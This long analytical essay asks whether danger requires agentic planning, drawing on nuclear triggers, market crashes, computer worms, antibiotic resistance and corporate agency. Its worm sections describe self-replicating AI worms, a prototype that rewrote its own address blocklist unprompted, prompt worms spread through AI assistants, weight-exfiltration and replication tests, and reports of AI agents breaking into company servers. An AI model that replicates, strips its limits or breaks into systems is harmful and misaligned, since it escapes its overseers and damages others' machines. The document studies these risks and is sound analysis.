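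Kahn used the doomsday machine to argue that a deterrent can be too automatic. The machine would be frightening and hard to evade, but people couldn't control it, and a single failure would kill everyone. Even a very reliable trigger might fail eventually. A 0.1% chance of going off by mistake each year adds up to about 5% over 50 years.

The computer's rule is about as simple as the one in Knight's router. It counts explosions and acts when the count reaches five, and it doesn't need to predict what the resulting explosion will do. The computer is dangerous because of what it is wired to, and making it more intelligent would not make the device more powerful.

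The Soviet Union built a system, Perimeter, that partly resembled Kahn's machine. It went on duty in 1985 and was meant to ensure retaliation even if an attack killed the country's leaders. David Hoffman describes it in *The Dead Hand* (2009), drawing on accounts from people who had worked on it. The military command would first activate the system in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions and officers in a deep bunker lost contact with the leadership, the officers could launch rockets that would fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the remaining missiles.

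People still disagree about how automatic Perimeter was. According to Hoffman, Soviet designers considered a version with no humans in it, but the leadership rejected the idea. Other accounts say the system could launch by itself, or that the officers had so little discretion that a launch would have been almost automatic. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service, but outsiders can't verify what it does now.

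Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on Perimeter, thought the system made war less likely. Leaders who see signs of an attack may feel they have to launch before their missiles are destroyed, even though the warning could be false. If they know retaliation will happen anyway, they can wait. The argument is reasonable for a system that acts only after real explosions, but it depends on the sensors working and on the officers being able to tell whether the government has been destroyed or a telephone line has just failed.

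The trigger is part of a weapon that people planned, as a defender of the criterion can point out. That would be a good reason not to call the trigger an agent, but it doesn't make the trigger any safer. The builders intend it to prevent a war, and a false alarm would kill people against the wishes of everyone involved.

### When a halt is enough

A trading halt stops the feedback between sales and prices and gives buyers time to return. After the flash crash, CME Group (2010) credited its five-second pause with the recovery in prices and urged regulators to require similar pauses across markets. Kirilenko and colleagues also recommend short pauses. But the recovery may have had another cause. Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of trades in a fund that tracks the S&P 500 arrived later and later during the crash. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the data feed began to mark these reports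 as late, and prices started to recover immediately afterwards. Buyers may have returned because they could trust the data again. Aldrich and colleagues call this explanation preliminary, and the halt may have helped the data catch up.

A halt can also backfire if traders see it coming. In January 2016, China began to suspend share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and to close the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, the second time within half an hour of opening, and the regulator dropped the rule that day. Many observers thought that people had rushed to sell before a halt could stop them. In the formula's terms, the expected halt had increased g. Here the ability to plan did make things worse, because traders could foresee the halt and sell first. A program that just sells 9% of recent volume can't do that.

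| Case | Size of the harm | Would a halt end it? |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 flash crash | Hundreds of billions of dollars of share value, gone for a few minutes | Yes, if it covered every connected market |
| Knight Capital | Over $460 million, mostly one company's money | Yes, at once, but the staff had no procedure for it |
| Pricing programs | Higher prices for as long as the programs run | Yes, but someone has to notice the problem first |
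| Automatic nuclear retaliation | Possibly billions of deaths | Only before launch |

Pricing programs could easily do more financial harm than Knight's router. If they raised prices by 5% in a market worth $10 billion a year, customers would pay an extra $500 million a year, and there would be no crash to alert anyone. US competition law would not clearly help, since it mainly forbids agreements between competitors and these programs raise prices without one.

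Lili Xia and colleagues (2022) estimate that a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people, mostly through famine. The estimate depends on uncertain models of climate and farming, but the harm from even a small fraction of those deaths would far exceed the $1 trillion threshold for a catastrophe.

Carlsmith expects the harm from systems that don't seek power to be limited by the power they already have. Knight's router, for example, could lose only as much money as its owner's accounts and the exchanges allowed. But this limit doesn't make an automatic nuclear trigger safe, because its builders have already given it the power to destroy cities.

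## Computer worms that spread without planning

Every copy of a computer worm looks for more machines to infect, so a worm that starts on one machine may control tens of thousands a few minutes later. Unlike Knight's router, it can therefore do far more harm than its initial power would allow.

### How Slammer grew

The simplest model of a worm assumes that every copy tries random addresses at a constant rate. Let i be the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected, and K the number of vulnerable machines that one copy finds per second. As the worm spreads, more of the machines it finds already have a copy, and only a share 1 − i of them are new. The infected share therefore grows at the rate

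di/dt = K i (1 − i).

While i is small, growth is almost exponential, with a doubling time of ln 2 / K. It slows once the worm has infected more than half of the vulnerable machines.

The Slammer worm appeared on January 25, 2003, and spread through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, which makes K about 0.08 per second. The researchers' first announcement, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm* (2003), reported at least 75,000 infected machines. Starting from one copy, the worm would reach that number in about 140 seconds if it kept doubling at the initial rate. The full equation, which accounts for the spread slowing as fewer uninfected machines remain, predicts that 90% of them would be infected after about 165 seconds.

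The real outbreak took about 10 minutes to get that far. It matched the model for roughly the first 40 seconds, but the copies soon sent so much traffic that they clogged the networks they were using, which slowed their spread. The internet had about 4.3 billion possible addresses, so a random try had about a one in 57,000 chance of hitting one of the 75,000 vulnerable machines. For the number of copies to double every 8.5 seconds, each copy had to make about 4,700 tries per second. At the peak, about three minutes in, all the copies together made 55 million tries per second, or only about 730 each if they had infected nearly all 75,000 machines by then.

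The Slammer worm was 376 bytes long, about as many characters as a short paragraph, and had no model of the network or anything else. A planner that wanted to spread quickly might have foreseen that its own traffic would slow it down, and sent less. Slammer did harm by overloading networks and disabling database servers, though it contained no instructions to damage anything.

### The Morris worm and NotPetya

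In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released one of the first worms to spread across the internet. The usual estimate is that it infected 6,000 machines, a tenth of those online, but this was little more than a guess. The US General Accounting Office (1989) gave damage estimates ranging from $100,000 to $10 million.

Morris apparently didn't intend to damage anything. The appeals court in *United States v. Morris* (1991) explained that his worm checked whether each machine already had a copy. He expected administrators to make their machines falsely report one, so he had the worm copy itself anyway one time in seven. In the growth equation, this means that the number of copies would keep growing at a rate of K/7 even after every vulnerable machine was infected. The extra copies slowed machines down until many of them crashed. Morris had misjudged how often the copies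 would check a machine, and the worm could not detect his mistake.

NotPetya, which destroyed data on the machines it reached, did about a thousand times as much damage as the highest estimate for Morris's worm. It began spreading in June 2017 through a hijacked update to a Ukrainian accounting program. Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* (2018) that the White House put the total damage at $10 billion, including about $300 million for the shipping company Maersk. People aimed this worm, and the United States charged six Russian military intelligence officers over it in 2020, so much of the blame belongs with the people who used it. But it spread far beyond Ukraine and reached the Russian state oil company Rosneft.

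Ten billion dollars is 1% of the $1 trillion threshold for a catastrophe. Estimates for hypothetical worms are higher but still fall short. Nicholas Weaver and Vern Paxson (2004) estimated that a plausible worst-case worm could cost the United States $50 billion or more, and a 2019 report from the insurance market Lloyd's of London estimated losses of up to $193 billion worldwide in one scenario. These figures are guesses, and more of the economy depends on computers now.

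### What planning would add

Carlsmith distinguishes computer viruses from power-seeking AI because viruses lack the relevant agency and intelligence. He expects people to contain harm from systems that don't seek power, partly because those systems won't try to keep their power when people intervene. Worms don't try to either, but this is less reassuring than it seems because a worm can survive a clean-up without reacting to it.

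Suppose people clean infected machines at a rate c, and the machines stay vulnerable afterwards. The equation becomes

di/dt = K i (1 − i) − c i.

If c is greater than K, the worm dies out. Otherwise the infected share of vulnerable machines settles at 1 − c/K.

The cleanup of Mirai, a program that took over home routers and cameras in 2016, gives some realistic values for c. NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?* reports that quarantining infected homes cleared 92% of infections in 14 days, compared with 74% when nobody notified the customers. If infections are cleared at a constant rate, c is about 0.18 per day with quarantine and 0.10 without notification. A worm that would otherwise double every five days has a K of about 0.14 per day, so it would die out under quarantine but persist on about 31% of vulnerable machines if nobody notified the customers. Hadi Asghari, Michael Ciere and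 Michel van Eeten (2015) found that a real worm, Conficker, was still on about a million machines six years after it appeared.

A worm's weakness is that one patch works against every copy. Microsoft had fixed the flaw Slammer used the summer before the worm spread, and an expert quoted by IT World Canada called the worm "pretty easy" to remove. A worm that could plan might look for another flaw once people had closed the first. Worms already adapt this way with their authors' help. Conficker's authors released new versions as defenders found ways to block it, and Mirai ran on many types of device because people had prepared it for each. Michael Bailey, who has studied worms since the early 2000s, says in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that AI might automate this work, which would "redistribute" it without adding anything new. That seems right about the kind of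 attack, but automating the work would still matter for containment, because police can arrest a human author.

Planning could also improve a worm's choice of targets. Almost all of Slammer's attempts failed, and it was as likely to hit a hobbyist's server as a hospital's. But an AI worm might be less selective than human attackers. Nicolas Papernot of the University of Toronto points out in Engadget's *Researchers show how AI-powered worms could wreak havoc on the internet* that human attackers concentrate on valuable targets because their time and computing power are limited, whereas a worm that runs on stolen computers can attack everything at almost no extra cost.

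Concealment would lower c, since people can't clean up an infection they haven't found. But a worm that carries its own language model is hard to hide. A small model with 9 billion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up 4.5 gigabytes, about 12 million times the size of Slammer. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* reports that transfers this large would leave noticeable traces, and that a worm would have to give up speed to be stealthy. Google's security researchers similarly found that the automated attack tools criminals were using in 2026, which weren't worms, "currently trade stealth for velocity", according to TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack*.

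### Worms that use language models

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype worm that adapts without its creators' help. It uses a language model to examine each machine it encounters and work out how to attack it. The model runs on infected machines, so no AI company can cut off access to it.

The researchers released the worm on an isolated network of 33 machines with known weaknesses, in 15 one-week runs. On average it copied itself to 20.4 of them, according to Help Net Security's *Autonomous AI-driven worm can reason its way through corporate networks* (2026). Only 44% of its attempts to break in succeeded. Most failures came from badly formed code that implemented a sound strategy. Copies could make up for this by trying separately, since at least one of three independent attempts at those odds would succeed 82% of the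 time.

The worm also read security notices and used flaws that became public after its model's training ended. Its code contained a list of blocked addresses, which it rewrote unprompted. Slammer couldn't have removed a limit like that. A worm that can plan may therefore be harder for both its makers and its victims to control.

These results give little indication of how far the worm would get on a well-maintained network. It relied on publicly known flaws and did nothing to hide itself, so existing detection methods should still work against it, as HotHardware's *New AI Cyber Worm Thinks Up Its Own Attacks To Infect Computers* notes. In November 2026, TecnoAndroid's *Worm AI, i test mostrano malware che si adattano come un polpo* described AI worms as experiments that nobody had yet observed in the field.

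Another kind of worm consists only of text. Morris II, an early example, was a prompt that got AI email assistants to pass it on. *AgentWorm* (2026) reports an attack that spreads in a similar way among autonomous agents and, unlike earlier ones, persists after the first exchange. Some of the models running these agents were much better than others at blocking it.

### Tests of self-replication

People write worms to spread, but researchers also test whether AI systems could spread without anyone having written them to do so. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls this capability autonomous replication and defines it as copying, spreading and adapting to obstacles without human help. Slammer could copy itself and spread without human help, but it could not adapt to obstacles.

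Early results seemed to conflict. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues built RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that cover obtaining resources, getting a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of its developer's control, installing them elsewhere, and keeping them running. The five leading models they tested passed many of the tasks but posed no credible threat. In March 2025, however, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) claimed that current systems could already complete the process from start to finish. Both could be right, because copying a model on a machine where its files are freely available is much easier than getting it out of a guarded company network. A pass therefore means little until we know what obstacles the system faced.

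The same problem affects a more recent result from Anthropic. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, suggest that small models may be months away from spreading across cheap household devices, with a doubling time of days. One 9-billion-parameter model could get a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman project that small models will overcome this by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

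In the full test, a much larger model called GLM-5.2 spread across all eight simulated devices in four of five trials, and seven in the other. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* points out that GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters, ran on a separate server and installed a different, far smaller model on the devices instead of copying itself. The devices had also been deliberately left open to attack. In another experiment, 15 real TV boxes working together ran a 26-billion-parameter model at 0.39 tokens (word fragments) per second, so writing a 1,000-token plan would take them about 43 minutes.

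Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) reports that Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in the post. Chris Canal, whose company evaluates AI models, would have expected the danger only slightly later, around the summer of 2027. The projection extends a trend, and the test behind it leaves out much of what a real worm would face. The projection is therefore better evidence that small models are improving than that they will spread on their own by a particular date.

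*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) distinguishes AI worms that people release deliberately from agents that replicate on their own initiative. It says that current systems may have no lasting motivation to replicate, even if they are able to. A released worm doesn't need that motivation, because its author supplies the goal.

### Where a worm becomes a planner

A worm can use a language model without planning. For example, it might use the model only to reword the messages it sends to random addresses. Giving a worm more rules doesn't make it plan either. A worm that tries one flaw on Windows machines and another on Linux machines is following a table that its author wrote, and we can predict its behavior from that table.

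Guan and colleagues' prototype, by contrast, builds up a picture of a machine, chooses an attack that should work on it, carries it out, and finds a way around unexpected failures. This is close enough to Carlsmith's definition of agentic planning that asking what would help the prototype spread should be a good way to predict its behavior. It isn't an APS system, because it doesn't outperform the best human hackers, and nothing in the results shows that it understands what power over people would bring.

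Whether a worm counts as a planner depends on what we include in the system. In the prototype, an infected sensor too weak to run the model sends its queries to a more powerful infected machine, so the network of infected machines can plan even though the sensor alone can't. A text worm such as Morris II contains no planner and relies on the planning of the agents that read it, much as a biological virus relies on the machinery of the cell. The worm is a planner only if we count those agents as part of it. Otherwise, it is a non-planner that can do whatever its hosts can plan.

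## Natural selection and other selection processes

Every copy of the Slammer worm was identical, so the worm did not get better at spreading over time. Bacteria also multiply by copying themselves, but their copies sometimes contain errors. If an error helps a bacterium survive, its descendants inherit the error and make up a growing share of the population. Over enough generations, this process of natural selection can produce something as elaborate as an eye without any plan.

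Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?* uses three conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Individuals must vary, their differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and their offspring must inherit those differences. None of these conditions requires a goal or a model of the world. Some bacteria make an enzyme that breaks down penicillin, and others have pumps that push drugs out of the cell. An engineer who wanted to protect bacteria from antibiotics might design similar defenses, but the bacteria have them because ancestors with slightly better versions left more descendants. Natural selection, like a forest fire, has no model of what it brings about, so it isn't an agentic planner.

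### How a rare strain takes over

Let p be the share of a population that has some trait, and w the average number of offspring that an individual with the trait leaves. The share in the next generation is

p' = p w / (mean w),

where mean w is the average number of offspring across the whole population. The trait spreads whenever w is above that average.

Suppose one bacterium in a million is resistant to a drug, and resistant bacteria leave 1.1 descendants for every one that the others leave. The ratio of resistant to ordinary bacteria starts at 1 to 999,999 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation, so the resistant strain reaches half the population after ln(999,999) / ln(1.1) generations, or about 145.

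For most of that time, the change is hard to notice. The strain takes about 97 generations to reach 1% of the population and another 96 to go from 1% to 99%. If the bacteria divide every half hour, the whole takeover lasts about four days. An effective drug gives resistant bacteria a much bigger advantage than 10%. If they leave twice as many descendants as the others, they make up half the population after 20 generations.

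### Deaths from antibiotic resistance

The most detailed estimates of the harm come from the GBD 2021 Antimicrobial Resistance Collaborators (2024), whose study in *The Lancet* covers 1990 to 2021. They estimate that 1.14 million people died in 2021 (95% uncertainty range 1.00 to 1.28 million) who would have lived if the same bacterial infections had responded to drugs. Counting everyone who died of a resistant infection, including those whom a treatable one might also have killed, raises the estimate to 4.71 million (4.23 to 5.19 million). They forecast that deaths by the narrower count will rise to 1.91 million a year by 2050.

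The true uncertainty may be larger than these ranges suggest. Many poor countries have few laboratories that test for resistance, so the researchers had to fill large gaps in the data with statistical models.

*Antibiotic resistance increases evolvability and maximizes opportunities across fitness landscapes* notes that many resistant strains stay resistant after the drug is gone, even though resistance often slows a bacterium's growth when the drug is absent. Using a drug less may therefore not reverse resistance. Stephanie Schrag, Véronique Perrot and Bruce Levin (1997) found one reason in the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Strains resistant to the drug streptomycin had picked up further mutations that made up for the slower growth. When the researchers replaced the resistance gene in these strains with the original, drug-sensitive one, the strains grew worse than before, so they would have had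 to become less fit before they could become sensitive again by small steps.

### What a planner could do instead

Biologists call such an obstacle a fitness valley. A planner can cross one on purpose. For example, a chess engine that looks far enough ahead will give up its queen to force checkmate, even though its position looks terrible right after the sacrifice. But natural selection can't favor a bacterium for what its descendants might become, so it removes the worse design straight away.

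Very large populations can still cross a fitness valley by luck. Suppose a bacterium needs two mutations, each of which makes it 10% less fit on its own, though together they make it fitter. If each mutation happens once in a million divisions, about one bacterium in 100,000 will have only the first mutation at any time, and about as many will have only the second, because new cases keep replacing those that selection removes. About two bacteria in every 100 billion will then gain the mutation they lack in each generation. This happens about once every 50 generations in a population of a billion, but only about once every 50,000 generations in a population of a million.

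Selection also can't adapt a population to a threat that none of its ancestors has met. Resistance to a drug that nobody has invented brings no advantage, so a bacterium can have it only by accident or because the same trait is useful for something else. Doctors exploit this when they treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once. If one bacterium in 100 million happens to resist each of two drugs, only one in 10 million billion resists both, and a patient is unlikely to carry that many bacteria. If the patient took one drug at a time, the bacteria could become resistant to each in turn.

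Threats that recur are different, because selection can produce something that looks a lot like insurance. Suppose an active bacterium doubles each generation but dies if it meets a drug, while a dormant one survives either way without dividing. The drug arrives in one generation out of ten and reaches every bacterium at once. A strain that is always active grows fastest until the first dose, which wipes it out. If a share f of a strain is active, it multiplies by 1 + f in an ordinary generation and by 1 − f in a generation with the drug. Its long-run growth rate is

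0.9 ln(1 + f) + 0.1 ln(1 − f),

which is highest when f is 0.8. The strain that wins in the long run therefore keeps a fifth of its members dormant, as if it expected the drug. Real bacteria do something similar, though usually with far fewer dormant cells. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) applies a model of this kind to AI systems, because copies that share weights and infrastructure can all fail at the same moment.

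We can often predict what evolution will produce by supposing that it plans, but this gives the wrong answer when a better design can be reached only through less fit intermediate forms, or when a future danger is one the population has never faced.

Evolution among AI systems may not have these limits. According to Hungary's HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, such systems could pass on traits they acquire and improve by design rather than by accident. Boudry and Friederich expect AI to change in large leaps because engineers can partly predict what a change will do. This kind of selection could cross fitness valleys, but only because planners supply the new designs.

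### Selection among firms

"Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory" (1950), by the economist Armen Alchian, uses the same mechanism to explain business success. Alchian argued that a firm survives if it makes a profit, whether by calculation or by luck. Managers rarely know enough to maximize profit, though economists often assume that firms do. He imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road has any gas stations. Before long the only people still driving are on that road, and an observer might praise their foresight. Firms also copy the firms that survive, often without knowing which of their habits mattered, and some of the copies are improvements.

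*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) tested this with language models. Each run had 20 agents, all based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, that differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before its task. In each of 25 rounds, the agents solved an arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers and earned 100 units for any answer. One market fined them 500 units for a wrong answer. The other had no fine for mistakes but charged one unit per token written. New agents replaced bankrupt ones, and their prompts were altered copies of a successful agent's prompt.

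The agents didn't know the rules, and neither did the model that altered the prompts. Accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the market with fines and fell from 37% to 10% in the market that charged for tokens. The average agent in the market that charged for tokens initially wrote 309 tokens per problem and so lost about 209 units a round, which would use up its starting balance of 1,000 within five rounds. Agents that wrote less lasted longer, but they skipped the working they needed to get the right answer. Late in these runs, prompts contained lines such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". When the researchers removed agents at random instead, accuracy rose to 67%, so altering the prompts doesn't by itself explain the fall to 10%.

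None of the agents schemed to give customers worse answers for less money. But the experiment was an extreme case, because no one checked answers in the second market. Pilgrim and colleagues expect poor performers to do less well where buyers verify the work, but they point out that buyers often can't or don't.

### Wolves or dogs

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that competition will favor selfish AI systems, meaning those that spread at the expense of people. AI systems vary, and companies keep and copy the ones that perform best, so Lewontin's conditions hold. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, and will sometimes do better. Hendrycks expects companies and governments under competitive pressure to adopt such agents and give them more and more decisions to make. Unlike instrumental convergence, his argument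 doesn't require any system to work out that power is useful, because a tendency to gain power will spread if people copy the systems that have it.

Boudry and Friederich accept that Lewontin's conditions hold but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding also satisfies all three conditions, yet people have bred many dogs for obedience, often killing aggressive ones or preventing them from breeding. In the update rule, w depends on who controls reproduction. So far, people decide which AI systems to build, copy and withdraw, and they have reasons to get rid of deceptive or domineering ones. Boudry and Friederich call this domestication. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems competing and reproducing without human control would be a grave danger.

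Under this rule, if cutting corners makes a system 5% more likely to be copied, systems that do it will go from 1% of the population to half in about 94 generations, but they will die out if fines and lost customers turn that advantage into a 5% disadvantage. With a new model every six months, 94 generations would take 47 years, and a lot else will have changed by then. Prompts and agent settings could evolve much faster, since anyone can copy and edit them in minutes.

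Markets sometimes select for safety. Boudry and Friederich point out that flying became much safer while airlines competed hard for passengers. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. But passengers obviously care whether their plane crashes. A company that buys an AI agent may care much less about harm to other people, or may not find out about it.

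Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that domestication doesn't guarantee safety. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army might select AI systems for how well they kill. Breeders can also make mistakes when they don't understand what they are breeding. Some new potato varieties have turned out to be poisonous, and the inner workings of AI systems are hard to understand too.

### The dispute in 2026

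Müller, Steels and Szathmáry revived the argument in April 2026 in *Evolvable AI*. They separate "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. They think even breeding may fail, because people select AI systems for intelligence, which may make the systems harder to control, unlike the traits they select for in farm animals, such as the taste of their milk.

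In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that people have bred chess computers for greater ability for decades without making them harder to control. The comparison is weak because developers are now selecting for systems that understand and act in the world beyond a chessboard.

Boudry's reply to another objection is stronger. Müller and colleagues point out that many different people choose which AI systems to copy, and think this looks more like ecology than farming. Boudry answers that thousands of breeders with different tastes also produced the many dog breeds, and that this variety makes it less likely that every lineage will end up selfish. He concedes that some people will select for addictive or offensive systems, but says the resulting harm comes from human intentions. That may settle who is to blame, but in Pilgrim and colleagues' market, the answers got worse even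 though nobody wanted wrong answers.

In the most worrying scenario, attempts at control cause the evolution. Müller and colleagues compare imperfect containment of evolving AI to the use of antibiotics. Suppose each cleanup removes 90% of the copies of a self-spreading program but none of the few that can evade it. Evasive copies then have a tenfold advantage, and can go from one in a million to half of all copies in six cleanups. Boudry agrees that such programs would be very hard to eradicate. He expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and their defenders, and adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. He names humans as an exception, because we wiped out many large animals, but thinks AI systems that escaped control would face more evenly matched opponents, because people would have well-behaved AI systems on their side.

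In July, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered in *Reply to Boudry* that testers can only observe what a complex system does, so testing may miss a rare but catastrophic failure. They also cited two of the self-replication studies already discussed. With so much at stake, they want regulators to act before the danger is obvious.

Boudry objects in *What Does AI Want?* that precaution has downsides of its own, and that people bred animals for millennia by outward traits alone. His main point is that evolved creatures have lasting drives, including a drive to stay alive, whereas AI systems have narrow goals that people give them and do nothing until somebody asks. His point about AI systems is less reassuring than it sounds, because OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers in July while working on tasks that people had given them.

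Both sides support banning the release of self-replicating agents. They disagree about how close we are to needing the ban, and there is no agreed way to measure that yet. Rana and Singh's *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026) proposes that regulators assess how far a whole deployment can evolve, as well as what its model can do.

### Selection as a source of planners

A defender of the criterion can accept all this and say that selection is dangerous chiefly because it can produce planners, as it produced humans. Boudry and Friederich also say that blind selection is dangerous partly because it can create creatures that reason about how to survive. On this view, a process can produce planners without itself planning. Carlsmith notes that humans can control much of how they build AI systems, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer the evolution of humans.

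Training could produce planners in a similar way. It repeatedly adjusts a network's numbers to improve its score, and a planning procedure can appear without anyone writing it. For example, Leela's network learned to look ahead by training on games and search results. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) compares training to the development of a single organism, and the choices of developers, customers and regulators to natural selection. Either process could favor planning if planning improves scores or sales.

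Antibiotic resistance doesn't fit this defense. Resistant bacteria plan no better than the ones they replace, and they kill people because drugs no longer stop them. Human planners helped create the problem by using antibiotics heavily in hospitals and on farms, but they were trying to cure infections or raise livestock. Resistance also doesn't depend on people, because microbes were making antibiotics long before humans did. Vanessa D'Costa and colleagues (2011) found resistance genes in 30,000-year-old permafrost.

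The harm is also large enough to count as a catastrophe. At $10 million per life, 1.14 million deaths a year come to $11.4 trillion, over eleven times the $1 trillion threshold. Most of the deaths are in poorer countries, where governments generally use lower values, but the total would pass the threshold even at $1 million per life. If "dangerous" means able to cause a catastrophe, a process can be dangerous without planning.

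Losing antibiotics would not cause human extinction, however. If every antibiotic stopped working tomorrow, many infections would become as deadly as they were in the 1930s, and routine surgery and cancer treatment would be much riskier. Millions more people would die, but humanity survived without these drugs for its whole history before then. A defender of the planning criterion who claims only that an existential catastrophe requires planners can therefore accept antibiotic resistance as a real exception at a smaller scale.

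## Corporations, bureaucracies and markets

Bacteria evolve resistance without planning. In a company, almost everyone plans, but the company's overall plan may not be in any one person's head. To apply the planning criterion to such a group, we have to decide whether the criterion refers to the group as a whole or to its members.

### A planner made of non-planners

Suppose the modules of Carlsmith's automated chief executive propose three plans, forecast what each would earn, and predict whether human judges would find each legal and ethical. The results below are invented.

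| Plan | Forecast earnings | Predicted chance that the judges approve |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up deliveries | $40 million | 95% |
| Raise prices in small towns | $60 million | 85% |
| Fix prices with a competitor | $90 million | 10% |

If the company picks the most profitable plan with at least an 80% chance of approval, it raises prices in small towns. The forecasting module would have done the same calculations for a plan to lose money, and the module that assigns tasks would have divided up that plan too. The company pursues profit because of how the modules are connected. If a manager lowers the required chance of approval to 5%, the company starts fixing prices, although every module works as before.

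Carlsmith stresses that somebody designed the system to do this kind of planning. He thinks modules might also combine into something like an agent without anyone intending it.

Even the designed version can adopt a plan that its own safeguards were meant to block. If one module proposes 1,000 plans, 100 of them illegal, and the legal check stops 95 of those and approves every legal plan, only 5 of the 905 approved plans (0.6%) are illegal. But if breaking the law is more profitable than any legal plan, those five have the highest forecasts, and the company adopts one of them even though no module aimed to get around the law.

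People could do some of the modules' work, such as the legal check. Carlsmith thinks this might be a useful restraint, but he expects pressure to replace these people as AI systems get faster and human work slows the system down. Reviewers who approved everything also wouldn't restrain the system.

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy et al., 2025) offers a test for agency in a whole system. The test is close to Carlsmith's definition of planning, but also requires the system to adapt when its actions start to have different effects. The system has to choose its means but need not choose its goals, so a company can pass even if its owners set them.

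Agency in this sense comes in degrees, and Miehling and colleagues argue that a group can have more of it than any of its members. They conclude that developers who study models one at a time will underestimate both the capabilities and the risks of groups of agents. Their work is a position paper, not an experiment, but METR's findings about the agents that attacked Hugging Face suggest the same.

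### When a group disagrees with its members

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some groups are agents in their own right. On their account, an agent has beliefs, goals, and the ability to act on both. A company can have all of these, and its beliefs can differ from those of most of the people in it.

Suppose three directors agree to build a factory only if demand is high and costs are low.

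| | Is demand high? | Are costs low? | Build the factory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's views are consistent, but the board, voting by majority, accepts both conditions and rejects what follows from them. List and Pettit (2002) proved that, for questions linked in this way, no procedure can give every member equal weight, treat every question by the same rule, and still produce complete and consistent answers whatever the members think.

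The board can stay consistent by voting only on the two conditions and accepting the result, but it will then build a factory that two of its three directors oppose. Anyone predicting what the company will do has to know its procedure as well as its directors' opinions, and may do best by treating the company itself as the planner, which is enough to make it one by Carlsmith's standard. This doesn't mean that the company is wise or seeks power, and the directors can still change the procedure.

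Government offices vary more in whether they plan. A finance ministry plans when it forecasts the effects of several tax changes and picks one. An office that applies a fixed rule to each case isn't planning, but it may still do a lot of harm. Australia's Robodebt scheme used tax records to look for people who had received too much in benefits. It spread a person's annual income evenly over 26 two-week periods. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months, lost her job and then claimed benefits for six months appeared to have earned A$1,000 every two weeks, including while she was on benefits. As a result, the government told her to repay money she didn't owe.

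The automated scheme sent about as many letters in a week as staff had previously sent in a year when they checked such cases by hand. In 2021 a federal judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. Ministers and officials had planned the scheme to save money, but the averaging rule itself, like Knight Capital's router, could not plan ahead.

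### Prices and plans

A market coordinates far more people than any company does, and nobody runs it. In "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek used tin to explain how this works. If a mine closes or someone finds a new use for the metal, most users of tin see a higher price and use less, without needing to know which has happened.

As an example with invented numbers, let p be the price of a ton of tin in thousands of dollars. A cannery, which can easily switch to another metal, buys 14 − 3p tons a month. A solder maker, which can't, buys 6 − p. When the mines supply 12 tons a month, demand matches supply at p = 2, with the cannery buying 8 tons and the solder maker 4. If supply falls to 8 tons, the price rises to p = 3, and they buy 5 and 3 tons. The cannery cuts its purchases by three tons and the solder maker by only one, although neither knows anything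 about the other's business.

A market price serves the same purpose as a solver's shadow price, but nobody has to write down the whole problem. Hayek thought no central office could do as well, because much of the knowledge it would need is local and soon out of date. He thought markets still involve planning, and that the dispute was over whether one authority should do it or many people should each do some of it.

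A market contains planners, but that doesn't make it a planner. The tin market has no goal. If the cannery's customers became poorer, the cannery would buy less tin and the solder maker would buy more, but this change would be neither a success nor a failure for the market.

The economist Takashi Negishi (1960) showed that, under ideal conditions, a competitive market produces the same result as maximizing a weighted sum of everyone's welfare. This doesn't give the market a fixed objective, because the weights depend on what people own and change whenever someone inherits a house. The weighted sum also predicts market outcomes poorly outside those ideal conditions. For example, a planner maximizing people's welfare would leave enough fish in the sea to breed, but competing fishing boats often catch too many.

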